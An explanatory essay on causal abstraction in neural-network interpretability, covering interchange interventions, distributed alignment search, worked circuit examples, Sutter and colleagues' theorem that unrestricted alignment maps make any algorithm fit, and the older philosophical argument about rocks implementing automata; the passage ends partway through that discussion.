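# When do causal abstraction claims about neural networks carry evidential weight?

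## What a causal abstraction claim says

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple model of a system counts as a faithful simplification of a more detailed one. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out which algorithms trained neural networks run, use it to state and test claims that a network's many multiplications and additions carry out a short algorithm that a person can read. To test such a claim, an experimenter intervenes on part of the network's internal state, makes the matching change in the algorithm, and compares the two outputs. Agreement across many such interventions is the evidence for the claim.

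The evidential weight of the agreement is how much more probable the agreement is if the claim is true than if it is false. Agreement that would have occurred whatever the network was doing has no weight.

The theory of causal abstraction predates its use on neural networks. In 2017 Paul Rubenstein and colleagues defined when two causal models of the same system, one coarser than the other, agree on the effects of a set of interventions. Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern tightened the definition in 2019, and one of their versions requires each variable in the coarse model to summarise a separate group of variables in the fine one. A survey, *Causal Abstraction in Model Interpretability* (2024), credits Atticus Geiger and colleagues with first using these ideas to interpret AI models. Geiger's group began in 2020 by swapping activations between runs of a network, tied the practice to the formal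 theory in 2021, and introduced a score for partial agreement in 2022. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) replaced the brute-force search for matching parts with a learned one. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) recast a wide range of interpretability methods as special cases of the theory.

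### Causal models and interventions

A causal model is a set of variables, each with a function that computes its value from the values of other variables. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses the example of a small circuit with four inputs, x1 to x4, each either 0 or 1. The variable B1 is 1 if x1 = x2 and 0 otherwise, and B2 does the same for x3 and x4. The output C is 1 if B1 = B2 and 0 otherwise. The circuit therefore computes (x1 = x2) = (x3 = x4), which is true if the two pairs stand in the same relation, with the values matching in both pairs or in neither. Psychologists call this the hierarchical equality task and have used it to test relational reasoning in infants and nonhuman animals.

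An intervention on a causal model replaces a variable's function with a fixed value and recomputes everything downstream. If B2 is set to 1 in the circuit, C equals B1 regardless of x3 and x4. Interventions can distinguish models that ordinary runs cannot. For example, a sixteen-row lookup table matches the circuit on every input but has no B2 to set.

A neural network is also a causal model. Its variables are the activations of its units, and its functions are the weighted sums and nonlinearities that produce them. Whether a network implements an algorithm is therefore a question about two causal models, where the algorithm is the small, high-level one. Testing this requires choosing which values to force on the network, since an activation can be any real number. The usual method is an interchange intervention, which runs a model on one input, the base, while setting one internal part to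 the value it takes on another input, the source. Many papers call this activation patching. The algorithm's output after the swap follows from its definition, but the network's output has to be measured by experiment.

To run that experiment, one must know where the network represents a variable such as B1. A few units may represent only that variable, but trained networks tend to spread one variable over many units and to use each unit for several variables. The experimenter therefore re-describes the hidden state, which is the vector of activations at one layer (and, in a language model, at one token position). *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) calls the function that does this an alignment map. The map turns the hidden state into an equally long list of new coordinates and assigns some of these to each variable of the algorithm. It must be invertible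 so that the experimenter can convert the new coordinates back into activations that the network can process.

An interchange intervention through an alignment map φ then takes five steps:

1. Run the network on the base and on the source as far as the chosen layer, and record the hidden states h_base and h_source.
2. Encode both: z_base = φ(h_base) and z_source = φ(h_source).
3. In z_base, overwrite the coordinates that belong to the variable with their values in z_source.
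4. Decode the result with φ⁻¹ to get a new hidden state h\*.
5. Put h\* in place of h_base and run the remaining layers.

Steps 2 to 4 fit in one line, where P keeps the variable's coordinates and sets all others to zero, and I leaves every coordinate as it is:

h\* = φ⁻¹( P φ(h_source) + (I − P) φ(h_base) )

Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of interchange interventions after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues point out that if base and source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing and IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy. IIA measures something more when the two inputs differ. Under the definition that *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) adopts, a perfect score on every variable means that every possible intervention has the same effect on the network and the algorithm, but experiments on large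 networks test only a sample of these interventions.

### The circuit inside a small network

Geiger, Harding and Icard build by hand a network that implements the equality circuit. It has four inputs, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output y. Every layer multiplies the row of incoming values by a weight matrix and applies ReLU, the function that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. The weights are:

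```
      W1                 W2              W3

 1  -1   0   0      1  -1   1   0       1
-1   1   0   0      1  -1   1   0       1
 0   0   1  -1     -1   1   0   1      -0.99
 0   0  -1   1     -1   1   0   1      -0.99
```

The first hidden layer holds ReLU(x1 − x2), ReLU(x2 − x1), ReLU(x3 − x4) and ReLU(x4 − x3). If x1 = x2, the first two units are both 0; if not, exactly one of them is 1. Their sum is the distance a = |x1 − x2|, and the other two units sum to b = |x3 − x4|. From these the second hidden layer computes ReLU(a − b), ReLU(b − a), a and b, and the output is

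y = ReLU( |a − b| − 0.99 (a + b) )

When both pairs are equal, y is 0. When both are unequal, the bracket is −1.98 and y is again 0. When exactly one pair is unequal, y is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. So y = 0 stands for C = 1, and any positive y stands for C = 0.

The minus signs in W3 are essential. If those weights were +0.99, two unequal pairs would give y = 1.98, which is wrong. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues also subtract the corresponding terms in their formula for a larger network of the same design. A weight of exactly −1 would also fail, because y would then be 0 on every input.

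The alignment assigns the first two units of the first hidden layer to B1 and the last two to B2. Each variable is 1 if its two units have equal activations. The units of the second hidden layer are not assigned to any variable. Since each variable already has its own units, φ can leave the hidden state unchanged.

Take (1, 1, 0, 1) as the base and (0, 1, 0, 0) as the source, and give B1 its value from the source.

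| | Base | Source | Base, with B1 from source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit: B1, B2 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Circuit: C | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Network: first hidden layer | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1 |
| Network: second hidden layer | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| Network: y | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Network: y read as C | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The circuit predicts that the output flips to 1, and the network's output does flip. Neither the base nor the source gives 1 when run by itself, so the 1 cannot be the source's answer carried over with its hidden units. The 16 possible inputs give 256 pairs of base and source for B1. The network matches the circuit on all 256, because its later layers depend on the first hidden layer only through a and b.

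A wrong alignment scores lower, though perhaps not by as much as one might expect. Suppose someone assigned B1 to the first hidden unit alone. In the example above, the swap would then replace a 0 with a 0, and the output would not change, contrary to the prediction. Over all 256 pairs, the network would still agree with the circuit 176 times, an IIA of 69 percent. Chance agreement on a yes-or-no output accounts for a good part of that figure, so a middling IIA is hard to interpret by itself.

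The example also depends on where the swapped values come from. Under the rule that equal activations mean B1 = 1, the activations (1, 1) would count as an equality, but the later layers process them as an inequality, giving y = 0.02 when x3 = x4. No input made of zeros and ones produces (1, 1), so an interchange intervention that swaps both units together never puts the network in that state, although an experimenter could do so by setting the activations by hand.

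### How distributed alignment search learns a map

Gradient descent rarely produces a network as tidy as the hand-built one. Geiger, Wu and colleagues illustrate this with a network of two hidden units that computes the logical AND of two inputs. Its first layer rotates the input vector by 20 degrees. Its output is the sum of the two hidden activations minus 1.8, and counts as true if positive. Suppose the base input is (0, 1), the source input is (1, 1), and the variable that stores the first input takes its value from the source. AND then predicts true. Replacing the base's first hidden activation with the source's gives −0.26, which is false. Undoing the rotation, swapping the first coordinate and rotating back gives 0.08, which is true. The network does store the variable, but along a direction that doesn't align with any single hidden unit.

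Nobody can guess the rotation for a network with hundreds of units per layer, so distributed alignment search (DAS) learns it. The experimenter first fixes the trained network, the algorithm, the layer to intervene on, and the number of coordinates that each variable gets. The network's weights stay frozen throughout. Each training example consists of a base input, one or more source inputs, the variable or variables to swap, and the algorithm's output after the swap, which serves as the correct label.

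At each training step, DAS carries out the interchange intervention with the current rotation, compares the network's output with the label, and adjusts the rotation by gradient descent to reduce the cross-entropy error. This error falls as the network puts more probability on the labelled answer. Training changes only the rotation. Afterward, the experimenter counts how often the network's answer matches the label and reports that share as the IIA.

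An IIA from DAS is therefore the best score that the search could reach within a class of maps, and several choices affect how high that score can be. In the 2023 paper, the scores come from the training data and are the best of three runs with different random seeds. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) trains separate rotations for different numbers of coordinates, keeps the best combination, and measures accuracy on interventions held out from training. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced a variant, Boundless DAS, that learns the number of coordinates along with the rotation. The restriction to rotations reflects the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks encode features in linear subspaces of their hidden states. DAS does not require this restriction. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on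 neural networks* (2025) defines DAS with any learnable invertible function, and sets aside a leftover group of coordinates for activity that has no effect on behaviour.

The main test in the 2023 paper used a network trained on hierarchical equality, with random vectors as the objects to compare. The network had three hidden layers and solved the task perfectly. In the version with 16 units per layer and 8 coordinates per variable, DAS found a rotation of the first layer with an IIA of 100 percent for the algorithm that computes both equalities. IIA fell to 57 percent in the second layer and 50 percent, which is chance, in the third, as one would expect if the network had merged the two equalities into a final answer by then. Without rotation, a brute-force search over groups of units in the first layer reached only 60 percent. An algorithm whose single intermediate variable stores the identity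 of the first object also solves the task, but DAS could align it with the first layer at only 52 percent.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues also ran DAS on untrained networks with random weights, which perform at chance. The search could not raise the IIA in small networks, but it could once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16-dimensional input. They take this as a sign that DAS cannot create entirely new behaviour from random structure. The rise in the wide networks is more troubling, because those networks had not learned any algorithm for DAS to find.

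### Control, implementation and explanation

Papers often report a high IIA as "the network implements this algorithm", which can mean three different things.

A causal abstraction claim can be a claim about control, meaning that setting particular coordinates in the network to particular values changes the output in the way the algorithm predicts. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) measures exactly this for the inputs and interventions in the experiment. That may be enough for someone who only wants to steer the network on similar inputs.

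A claim of implementation further requires that the algorithm's variables correspond to parts of the network under one fixed translation, and that the causal relations between the variables carry over. Geiger, Harding and Icard treat the existence of such a translation as a necessary condition for implementing a computation. They test the idea on a difficult case, a second circuit for the equality task with two intermediate variables. D1 records whether x1 = x2. D2 computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the output copies D2. Nothing in this circuit records whether x3 = x4. But we can define a new variable B2 that is 1 when D1 = D2 and 0 otherwise, and B2 is then 1 exactly when x3 = x4. Replacing (D1, D2) with (D1, B2) loses no information, so it is a legitimate translation. Written in the new variables, the second circuit is the same as the original.

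Every intervention on the original circuit has a counterpart in the second, but some of the counterparts are strange. To force B1 to 1, one must set D1 to 1 and simultaneously rewire D2 so that it outputs only whether x3 = x4, regardless of x1 and x2. Many people would say that the second circuit therefore doesn't implement the first. Geiger, Harding and Icard acknowledge this intuition but are still inclined to say that it does, because the translation gives complete control. They attribute the discomfort to our sense of what makes a good explanation. However, Sutter and colleagues prove that, with no limit on the alignment map and under fairly mild assumptions, a perfect match exists between any network and any algorithm for its task. If all such translations count, learning that a network implements an algorithm tells us very little. A more informative claim requires specifying which translations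 are allowed.

The gap between control and implementation also appears in trained networks. In their second experiment, Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". They hypothesised an algorithm with one variable for whether the sentences contain a negation and another for whether the first word entails the second. DAS found a perfect alignment, 100 percent IIA, in the ninth layer. The researchers then trained a second rotation inside the entailment coordinates and found that these split almost perfectly (97 to 98 percent IIA) into one part for the identity of the first word and another for the identity of the second. The coordinates therefore controlled the output as an entailment variable would, but they stored the identities of the two words, and the network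 had not yet computed whether one entailed the other. The same check on the equality network gave chance-level results, so its coordinates for "the first pair is equal" did not contain the identity of the first object.

Explaining a network's behaviour requires still more. On Geiger, Harding and Icard's account, an algorithm explains the behaviour to the extent that it helps people predict what the network will do on untried inputs or after further training. In their example, a child succeeds at the equality task with one pair of shapes and one pair of faces. If the child has learned the general algorithm and can tell an upward arrow from a downward one, the child should also succeed when arrows replace the faces. Failure would show that the variable B2 had stood, at best, for sameness among faces. For a network, the prediction holds only if the new inputs reach the same internal parts by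 the same route, so that a pair of arrows sets the coordinates for B2 just as a pair of faces did. A translation that is foreign to the way the network works gives no reason to expect this, even with an IIA of 100 percent.

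## Why an unrestricted mapping can always be found

Sutter and colleagues presented their proof at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, in 2025. Their main result, Theorem 1, is that, under five assumptions, any algorithm for a task is an input-restricted distributed abstraction of any neural network that solves the task.

"Distributed" refers to the alignment maps. Each layer has its own map, and no two variables of the algorithm share a coordinate. The map only has to be a bijection between hidden states and vectors of coordinates. It doesn't have to be linear or even continuous, so two almost identical hidden states may get entirely different coordinates. The definition fixes the map only at the input, which stays unchanged, and at the output, which is read as the most probable answer.

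The network and the algorithm must agree on "input-restricted" interventions, which use only values that some actual input, or an earlier intervention of the same kind, would produce. Interchange interventions are input-restricted, but forcing the activations (1, 1) on the hand-built equality network is not. The theorem therefore guarantees 100 percent IIA on the kind of intervention researchers normally run, including those on several variables at once.

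An algorithm, for this purpose, is any deterministic causal model without loops that gives the right answer to every input when nobody intervenes. The five assumptions are:

1. Countable inputs. One can list the possible inputs as first, second, third and so on, even if the list never ends.
2. Injective layers. Two different inputs never lead to the same hidden state, at any layer.
3. Reachable outputs. At every layer, and for every possible answer, there is some hidden state from which the remaining layers rank that answer strictly first.
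4. Matchable ordering. The network has enough layers and units to give every variable a unit of its own, in an order that fits the algorithm, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
5. A correct network. The network's top answer is right for every input.

### A two-bit example

Suppose the inputs are two bits, a and b, and the correct output is a XOR b, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. The algorithm copies a into an inner variable V and then outputs V XOR b.

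Another network works differently. Its early layers turn the input into a hidden state of two numbers, (p, q), where p = a XOR b and q = a. Its last layer outputs 1 if p is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The hidden state therefore already contains the answer, p. It also stores a as q, but nothing downstream depends on q.

The obvious alignment assigns q to V. Whenever the source and the base differ in a, the algorithm predicts that the output will flip, but swapping q does not change the output. The network's output therefore matches the algorithm's on only 8 of the 16 pairs of base and source.

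A better map gives each hidden state two labels, one for the value of a and one for the identity of the whole input:

| Input (a, b) | Hidden state (p, q) | Label for V | Label for the input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | (1, 0) | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | (1, 1) | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | (0, 1) | 1 | 4 | 0 |

The two labels are the new coordinates. An interchange intervention on V overwrites the label for V and keeps the label for the input. If the source has the same a as the base, the labels don't change, decoding returns the base's own hidden state, and the output is right because the network solves the task. If a differs, the swap creates one of four label pairs that no input produces. Since no natural hidden state already has one of these pairs, the inverse map may send each pair to any unused hidden state with the wanted output. One choice is:

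| Labels after the swap | Base (a, b) | Algorithm's output | Hidden state chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0, 0 | 1 | (1, 10) |
| (1, 2) | 0, 1 | 0 | (0, 10) |
| (0, 3) | 1, 0 | 0 | (0, 20) |
| (0, 4) | 1, 1 | 1 | (1, 20) |

The 10s and 20s are arbitrary, and other values of q would work if they keep the four states distinct and unused. Any one-to-one pairing of the remaining hidden states with the remaining labels completes the map, which then has an IIA of 100 percent.

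The label for the input reveals b, and the swapped label gives V, so whoever fills in the second table can compute V XOR b and choose a hidden state whose p equals it. The last layer then reads off p. The construction doesn't depend on how the network uses a, and this network doesn't use a at all. It relies only on the four inputs leading to four different hidden states and on each output having spare hidden states. The same construction gives a perfect match for an algorithm that stores a AND b as its inner variable and outputs 1 if at least one bit is 1 and the inner variable is 0.

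### The general proof

Real cases are harder because there may be infinitely many inputs, and because an algorithm's variables may sit in several layers, so that an intervention in one layer changes which states arise in the next. Sutter and colleagues deal with this by induction. They assign each variable a single coordinate in some layer, in an order that fits the algorithm, and then build the maps one layer at a time from the input to the output. At every layer they show that three conditions hold, whatever interventions came before:

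- The coordinate of each variable in the layer determines the value that the variable has in the algorithm.
- The remaining layers, run from the current hidden state, give the algorithm's answer.
- The spare coordinates determine the values of all variables in earlier layers.

All three hold at the input because the map leaves the input unchanged, there are no earlier variables, and the network solves the task. They also hold at a layer without variables, because its map leaves every state unchanged and injectivity ensures that the hidden state still determines everything the previous one did.

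At a layer with variables, we start with all the hidden states that can arise before any intervention in that layer. There are countably many, because there are countably many inputs and countably many combinations of earlier interventions. We give each state a number in each coordinate, so that no two states share a number in any coordinate. This is always possible because the real numbers are uncountable. Each coordinate alone then identifies the whole hidden state, and therefore the value of every variable so far. In the two-bit example, by contrast, the label for V held only the value of a.

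After a swap between two different states, at least one spare coordinate still identifies the base while another coordinate identifies a source, so the mixed vector never matches that of an ordinary state. The mixed vector determines the value of every variable after the intervention, and hence the algorithm's answer. The last step is to decode this vector to an unused hidden state from which the network gives that answer.

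The construction also can't run out of such states. By the assumption of reachable outputs, at least one hidden state gives the wanted answer a strictly higher score than any other. Because the network's output changes continuously with its hidden state, every state in a small enough ball around that one gives the same answer. The ball contains uncountably many states, and the construction uses only countably many.

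In symbols, let S be the set of hidden states that can arise at the layer before a swap, and let F stand for the remaining layers. Choose φ on S so that

φ(h)ᵢ ≠ φ(h′)ᵢ for every coordinate i and any two different states h and h′ in S.

Let M be the set of mixed vectors that swaps create and that lie outside φ(S). For each z in M, let y(z) be the algorithm's output under the matching intervention. Choose a one-to-one function D that gives every z in M a hidden state with

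D(z) ∉ S and argmax F(D(z)) = y(z).

The inverse map is then

- φ⁻¹(z) = the state h in S with φ(h) = z, if z is in φ(S);
- φ⁻¹(z) = D(z), if z is in M;
- any one-to-one pairing of what is left, for all other z.

The pairing in the last line exists because equally many hidden states and coordinate vectors remain after a countable set is removed from the whole space on each side. Sutter and colleagues give an explicit rule that maps most of the remaining states to their own coordinates.

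An interchange intervention between two different states produces a mixed vector z\*, decodes it to D(z\*), and runs the remaining layers to get argmax F(D(z\*)). This equals the algorithm's prediction, y(z\*), because D was chosen to make the two equal. The mixed states then pass to the next layer, where they are among the states that can arise before a swap, and the same argument applies at each layer until the output. Choosing D requires knowing which hidden states lead to which answers, but not how the remaining layers compute those answers.

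### How plausible the assumptions are

Language models and image models have countable inputs, because there are countably many finite strings of tokens and finitely many images of a given size if each pixel takes one of 256 values per colour. Networks that take real-valued vectors do not meet this assumption, including the equality networks in Sutter and colleagues' experiments. On a computer, finite precision makes their inputs countable, but it also makes the number of possible hidden states finite. The construction then needs enough unused states, which is a mild requirement for layers of ordinary width.

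Injectivity looks more doubtful, because ReLU turns every negative number into 0. The hand-built equality network is not injective. Its first two hidden units are both 0 if x1 = x2, so the layer doesn't record whether the two matching objects were 0s or 1s. An algorithm might instead store x1 and compare it with x2 afterwards. With (0, 0, 0, 0) as the base, copying x1 from the source (0, 0, 0, 0) should then leave the output at 1, and copying it from the source (1, 1, 0, 0) should change the output to 0. The two sources have identical hidden states, so no alignment map can produce both results. The theorem therefore fails for algorithms that depend on information the layer loses.

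Transformers appear to lose very little information about their inputs. Sutter and colleagues prove that if the weights are drawn at random from continuous distributions, every layer of a transformer is injective with probability 1, meaning that different inputs produce different hidden states. Two inputs could produce the same hidden state only if some weight took one exact value, which has probability zero, and the sum of countably many zero probabilities is still zero. The proof covers the network before training and treats the activations at all token positions together as one hidden state, whereas many experiments intervene at a single position.

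*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) extends injectivity to trained models and to the final hidden state at the last token alone. The proof covers transformers that read text from left to right, with a finite vocabulary, a maximum prompt length, and smooth activation functions such as GELU. For any two prompts, the squared distance between their last-token states is an analytic function of the weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. This one isn't zero everywhere, because one can construct weights that give the two prompts different states. Random initial weights therefore have probability zero of giving them the same state. Training doesn't change this, because a step of gradient descent (with a step size between 0 and 1) can't map a region with volume into a set with no volume.

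The proof does not cover ReLU, which has a kink at 0, or weights rounded to a few bits. One can also force collisions, for example by giving two tokens the same embedding. But Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions when they compared the last-token states of 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web text and code, which gave about 5 billion pairs in each of several models. They also appended every token in the vocabulary to ten prompts with unusually close states, and found no collisions among the resulting 343 billion-plus pairs per model. Rounding the weights of three models to 4 or 8 bits caused no collisions either.

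Injectivity requires only that the distance between two states is not zero, and some of the distances are tiny. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair of states was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 apart after the last. Sutter and colleagues also checked their small equality network and found no collisions among 1.28 million inputs, in ten repetitions. In its third layer, the closest inputs with different correct outputs were about 0.09 apart, but the closest with the same correct output were only about 0.0003 apart. The network had almost merged inputs whose differences did not matter for the task, but the bijection in the proof separates them regardless of how close they are.

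The general proof assumes slightly more than these results establish. If an algorithm has variables in several layers, the later layers must also keep distinct the mixed states that earlier interventions created. Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem covers only states that prompts produce. Sutter and colleagues' theorem applies to any fixed countable set of states, but only before training. This gap doesn't matter if all the variables are in one layer.

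Reachability can fail in language models because of the softmax bottleneck. The last layer turns a hidden state into one score per token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The vocabulary may have tens of thousands of tokens and the hidden state only about a thousand dimensions, so many rankings of the tokens are impossible. Each token's score depends on the dot product of the hidden state and that token's weight vector. If one token's vector lies inside the convex hull of the other tokens' vectors, some other token always scores higher.

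Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, searched 150 public models for such tokens. They found some in 13 of the 143 translation models, all rare and noisy, and none in the 7 language models. Their test covers only the last layer, but the theorem also requires every answer to be reachable from earlier layers. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, prove that standard transformer blocks, which process a normalised copy of their input and add the result to the original, can produce any output vector from some input. In most interpretability experiments, the algorithm has only a few possible answers, and only those must be reachable.

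Under matchable ordering, "any algorithm" means any algorithm that fits inside the network. If each variable depends on the one before it, each needs a later layer than the last, so a chain of forty variables won't fit in a twelve-layer network. The equality circuit, whose two variables don't depend on each other, needs just one hidden layer with three units. Sutter and colleagues expect most reasonable algorithms to fit inside current models.

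The last assumption is that the network is right on every input. It is needed because the swap changes nothing when the base and the source are the same, so no alignment map can correct a wrong answer. A network with 99 percent accuracy satisfies the assumption only if one leaves out the inputs it gets wrong. Sutter and colleagues' theorem therefore doesn't cover their experiments on untrained networks, which also reached high IIA and need separate consideration.

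### What the theorem leaves open

Theorem 1 shows that a map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data. Building the map in the proof requires knowing every hidden state that can arise and which answer each one leads to. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting. An experimenter who trains a neural network to serve as φ has only a sample of interventions and a limited number of parameters, and can choose only from continuous maps. On the equality network, Sutter and colleagues trained such a map for the algorithm that stores the first object. It reached an IIA above 99 percent on a training set of 1,000 interventions, but no more than 55 percent on a training set of 1.28 million. They think their map had too little capacity for the function the proof describes.

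The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a learned map works on unseen inputs. The map in the proof works for every input only because it is built using every input. In the two-bit example, someone who had seen only three of the four inputs could fill in the tables for those three, but those entries wouldn't determine where to put the fourth. In one of Sutter and colleagues' tests, a map learned for an untrained language model failed on sentences with new names.

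The theorem also says nothing about restricted families of maps, and for linear maps the corresponding claim is false. The two-bit network meets all five assumptions, yet no linear map gives it a perfect IIA. For a linear φ, the formula for an interchange intervention simplifies to

h\* = h_base + Q (h_source − h_base), where Q = φ⁻¹Pφ is a fixed matrix.

The inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1) have hidden states (0, 0) and (0, 1), and both give the output 0. If (0, 0) is the base and (1, 1) the source, the algorithm predicts 1 XOR 0 = 1. With the roles reversed, it predicts 0 XOR 1 = 1, so both swaps would have to raise p from 0 to above 0.5. But reversing the roles reverses the sign of h_source − h_base. If one swap raises p, the other therefore lowers it by the same amount, and no choice of Q can satisfy both predictions.

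Sutter and colleagues define several stronger notions of abstraction but don't prove a comparable result for any of them. Constructive abstraction requires each variable to correspond to its own group of units, without an alignment map. Distributed abstraction without the input restriction allows an alignment map, but requires the network to match the algorithm under a wider set of interventions, including ones that use values no input would produce. Any algorithm that meets one of these stronger definitions also meets the weaker one in Theorem 1, but the reverse does not follow. The proof doesn't extend to the wider set of interventions because it relies on having only countably many mixed vectors to place. If an experimenter may set a coordinate to any real number, there are uncountably many, and the construction controls the network's answer for only countably many of them. Sutter and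 colleagues leave open whether another construction would work.

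## What the existence proof does to the evidence

If a perfect match exists between a network and every algorithm that solves its task and fits inside it, the existence of a match can't show which of those algorithms the network runs. Sutter and colleagues conclude that causal abstraction with unrestricted maps is vacuous. Geiger, Harding and Icard are inclined to accept that the network implements all of these algorithms, but they deny that every one explains what the network does.

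Sutter and colleagues argue that causal abstraction is missing an assumption about how networks encode information. If networks encode features in linear subspaces, an experimenter has a reason to search only among linear maps, where a match isn't guaranteed. Without a restriction on how features may be encoded, the experimenter has no principled way to limit the search, because more complex maps tend to score higher and nobody knows how much complexity is too much. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. Causal abstraction can't easily settle which encoding assumption is right, since the experimenter has to choose one before starting. They advise deciding case by case, using linear maps where there is reason to expect linear encoding and otherwise weighing a map's accuracy against its complexity.

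### The permissive account

Geiger, Harding and Icard define implementation in two steps. A translation first re-describes the network's variables using an invertible function. A constructive abstraction then groups the new variables so that each group stands for one variable of the algorithm, and intervening on a group has the effects that the algorithm specifies. The network implements the algorithm if some translation from an allowed class, C, makes such an abstraction possible. Implementation is a strict requirement if C contains only rotations, but Sutter and colleagues' theorem applies if C contains every invertible function.

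The reason for allowing every invertible function comes from James Woodward's interventionist theory of causal explanation. On this theory, explaining an outcome means identifying what makes a difference to it, which lets someone say what would have happened otherwise and, at least in principle, control the outcome. Even a very contrived translation meets that standard, because every change to the algorithm has a counterpart in the network with the predicted effect, and the counterparts are modular, so one can change one variable without changing the others. Ruling out contrived translations requires something more, such as a theory of which parts of a system are natural or of what its internal states represent, and Geiger, Harding and Icard point out that interventionism alone provides neither.

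They also compare the theorem with older results that researchers usually welcome, such as Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's 1970 argument that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. In those results, successful behaviour implies some internal structure that supports it. Viewed the same way, the proof of Theorem 1 gives a method for controlling a network in the terms of any suitable algorithm. Nobody could carry out this method on a large network, though, so the control is possible only in principle.

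### Relabelling a circuit

The second equality circuit from the first section shows what the permissive account has to accept. Write E(u, v) for the function that is 1 if u = v and 0 otherwise. For bits, E(u, v) = 1 + u + v, where sums are modulo 2, so that 1 + 1 = 0. The original circuit is

B1 = E(x1, x2), B2 = E(x3, x4), C = E(B1, B2).

The second circuit, which computes the final answer directly, is

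D1 = E(x1, x2), D2 = E(E(x1, x2), E(x3, x4)), C = D2.

Nothing downstream depends on D1. Now relabel its state by setting B1 = D1 and B2 = E(D1, D2). Substituting the definition of D2 gives

B2 = 1 + D1 + D2 = 1 + D1 + (1 + D1 + E(x3, x4)) = E(x3, x4),

because the two 1s cancel and so do the two D1s. The relabelling loses nothing, since the same algebra gives back D2 = E(B1, B2). And because C copies D2, C = E(B1, B2). These are the equations of the original circuit.

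For the earlier base (1, 1, 0, 1) and source (0, 1, 0, 0), the original circuit predicts that the output will flip to 1 when B1 takes its value from the source.

| | D1, D2 | B1, B2 | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| Source | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| Base, with D1 from source | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| Base, with B1 from source | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1 |

Copying D1 alone never changes the output, which agrees with the original circuit on 128 of the 256 pairs of base and source, while copying the relabelled B1 gives an output that agrees on all 256. The improvement comes from the decoding step, where the inverse map has to compute E(B1, B2) to restore D2 after the swap. This is the comparison that the original circuit makes last. The second circuit then only copies the result to its output.

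The oddity is plainer if one holds B1 at a fixed value b while the inputs vary. In the second circuit, this corresponds to setting D1 to b and replacing the function for D2 with E(b, E(x3, x4)). For b = 1 this is the rewiring from the first section, and for b = 0 it makes D2 the negation of E(x3, x4). (Geiger, Harding and Icard's printed example pairs the first rewiring with B1 = 0, but the algebra assigns it to B1 = 1.) To hold B2 at 1, one must make D2 copy D1, a variable that it doesn't normally depend on. Setting one variable in the algorithm therefore means replacing a function in the circuit. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that what represents "the first pair is equal" in this circuit is an operation on the circuit and not simply a set of its states.

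### What explanation adds

Geiger, Harding and Icard argue that a translation with complete control would be all anyone could ask for if the goal were to explain one exactly specified relation between inputs and outputs, in one artefact, at one moment. But researchers are almost never in that position. They have seen only a small sample of the system's behaviour, and tasks such as summarising a text extend well beyond any list of test items. Geiger, Harding and Icard therefore tie explanation to prediction.

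As the example of the arrows showed, the coordinates for B2 have to reflect how the network already works if the mapping is to support prediction and not just control. Geiger, Harding and Icard think this can partly justify preferring linear maps, because later parts of a system can easily use linearly decodable information. However, they expect some systems to need more complicated maps, and they set no general limit. They also see a reason to favour short, general algorithms, because both people and neural networks appear to learn compressed solutions, so the simplest description of a task may resemble what an effective learner has found.

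The permissive account also has difficulty with mistakes. Imagine a network that follows the equality circuit except for one unequal pair, which it treats as equal. An algorithm with that error built into B2 matches the network perfectly, so strictly speaking the network implements that algorithm and not the correct one. To say, as seems natural, that the network misrepresents the pair, one has to prefer the less accurate match, perhaps because it is simpler or because the larger system tends to correct such answers. Geiger, Harding and Icard acknowledge this. So even claims about what a network represents require some way of ranking the matches, which an unrestricted mapping doesn't provide.

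### The older argument about rocks

Philosophers of mind had a similar dispute decades earlier. In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical system implements every finite-state automaton, an abstract machine with a limited set of states and a rule for moving between them. If implementing the right automaton were enough to have a mind, a rock would have a mind. John Searle similarly concluded that his wall implements a word-processing program. Geiger, Harding and Icard, citing an overview by Mark Sprevak, trace an earlier version of the argument to Ian Hinckfuss.

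Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, responds to a construction of Putnam's. Suppose a rock passes through seven different physical states, s1 to s7, between 12:00 and 12:07. If we define A as "s1, s3, s5 or s7" and B as "s2, s4 or s6", the rock has gone through ABABABA, just as an automaton that alternates between A and B would. Chalmers objects that this describes only a single run, and that an implementation must also move to the right next state under other conditions and from states it happened not to enter.

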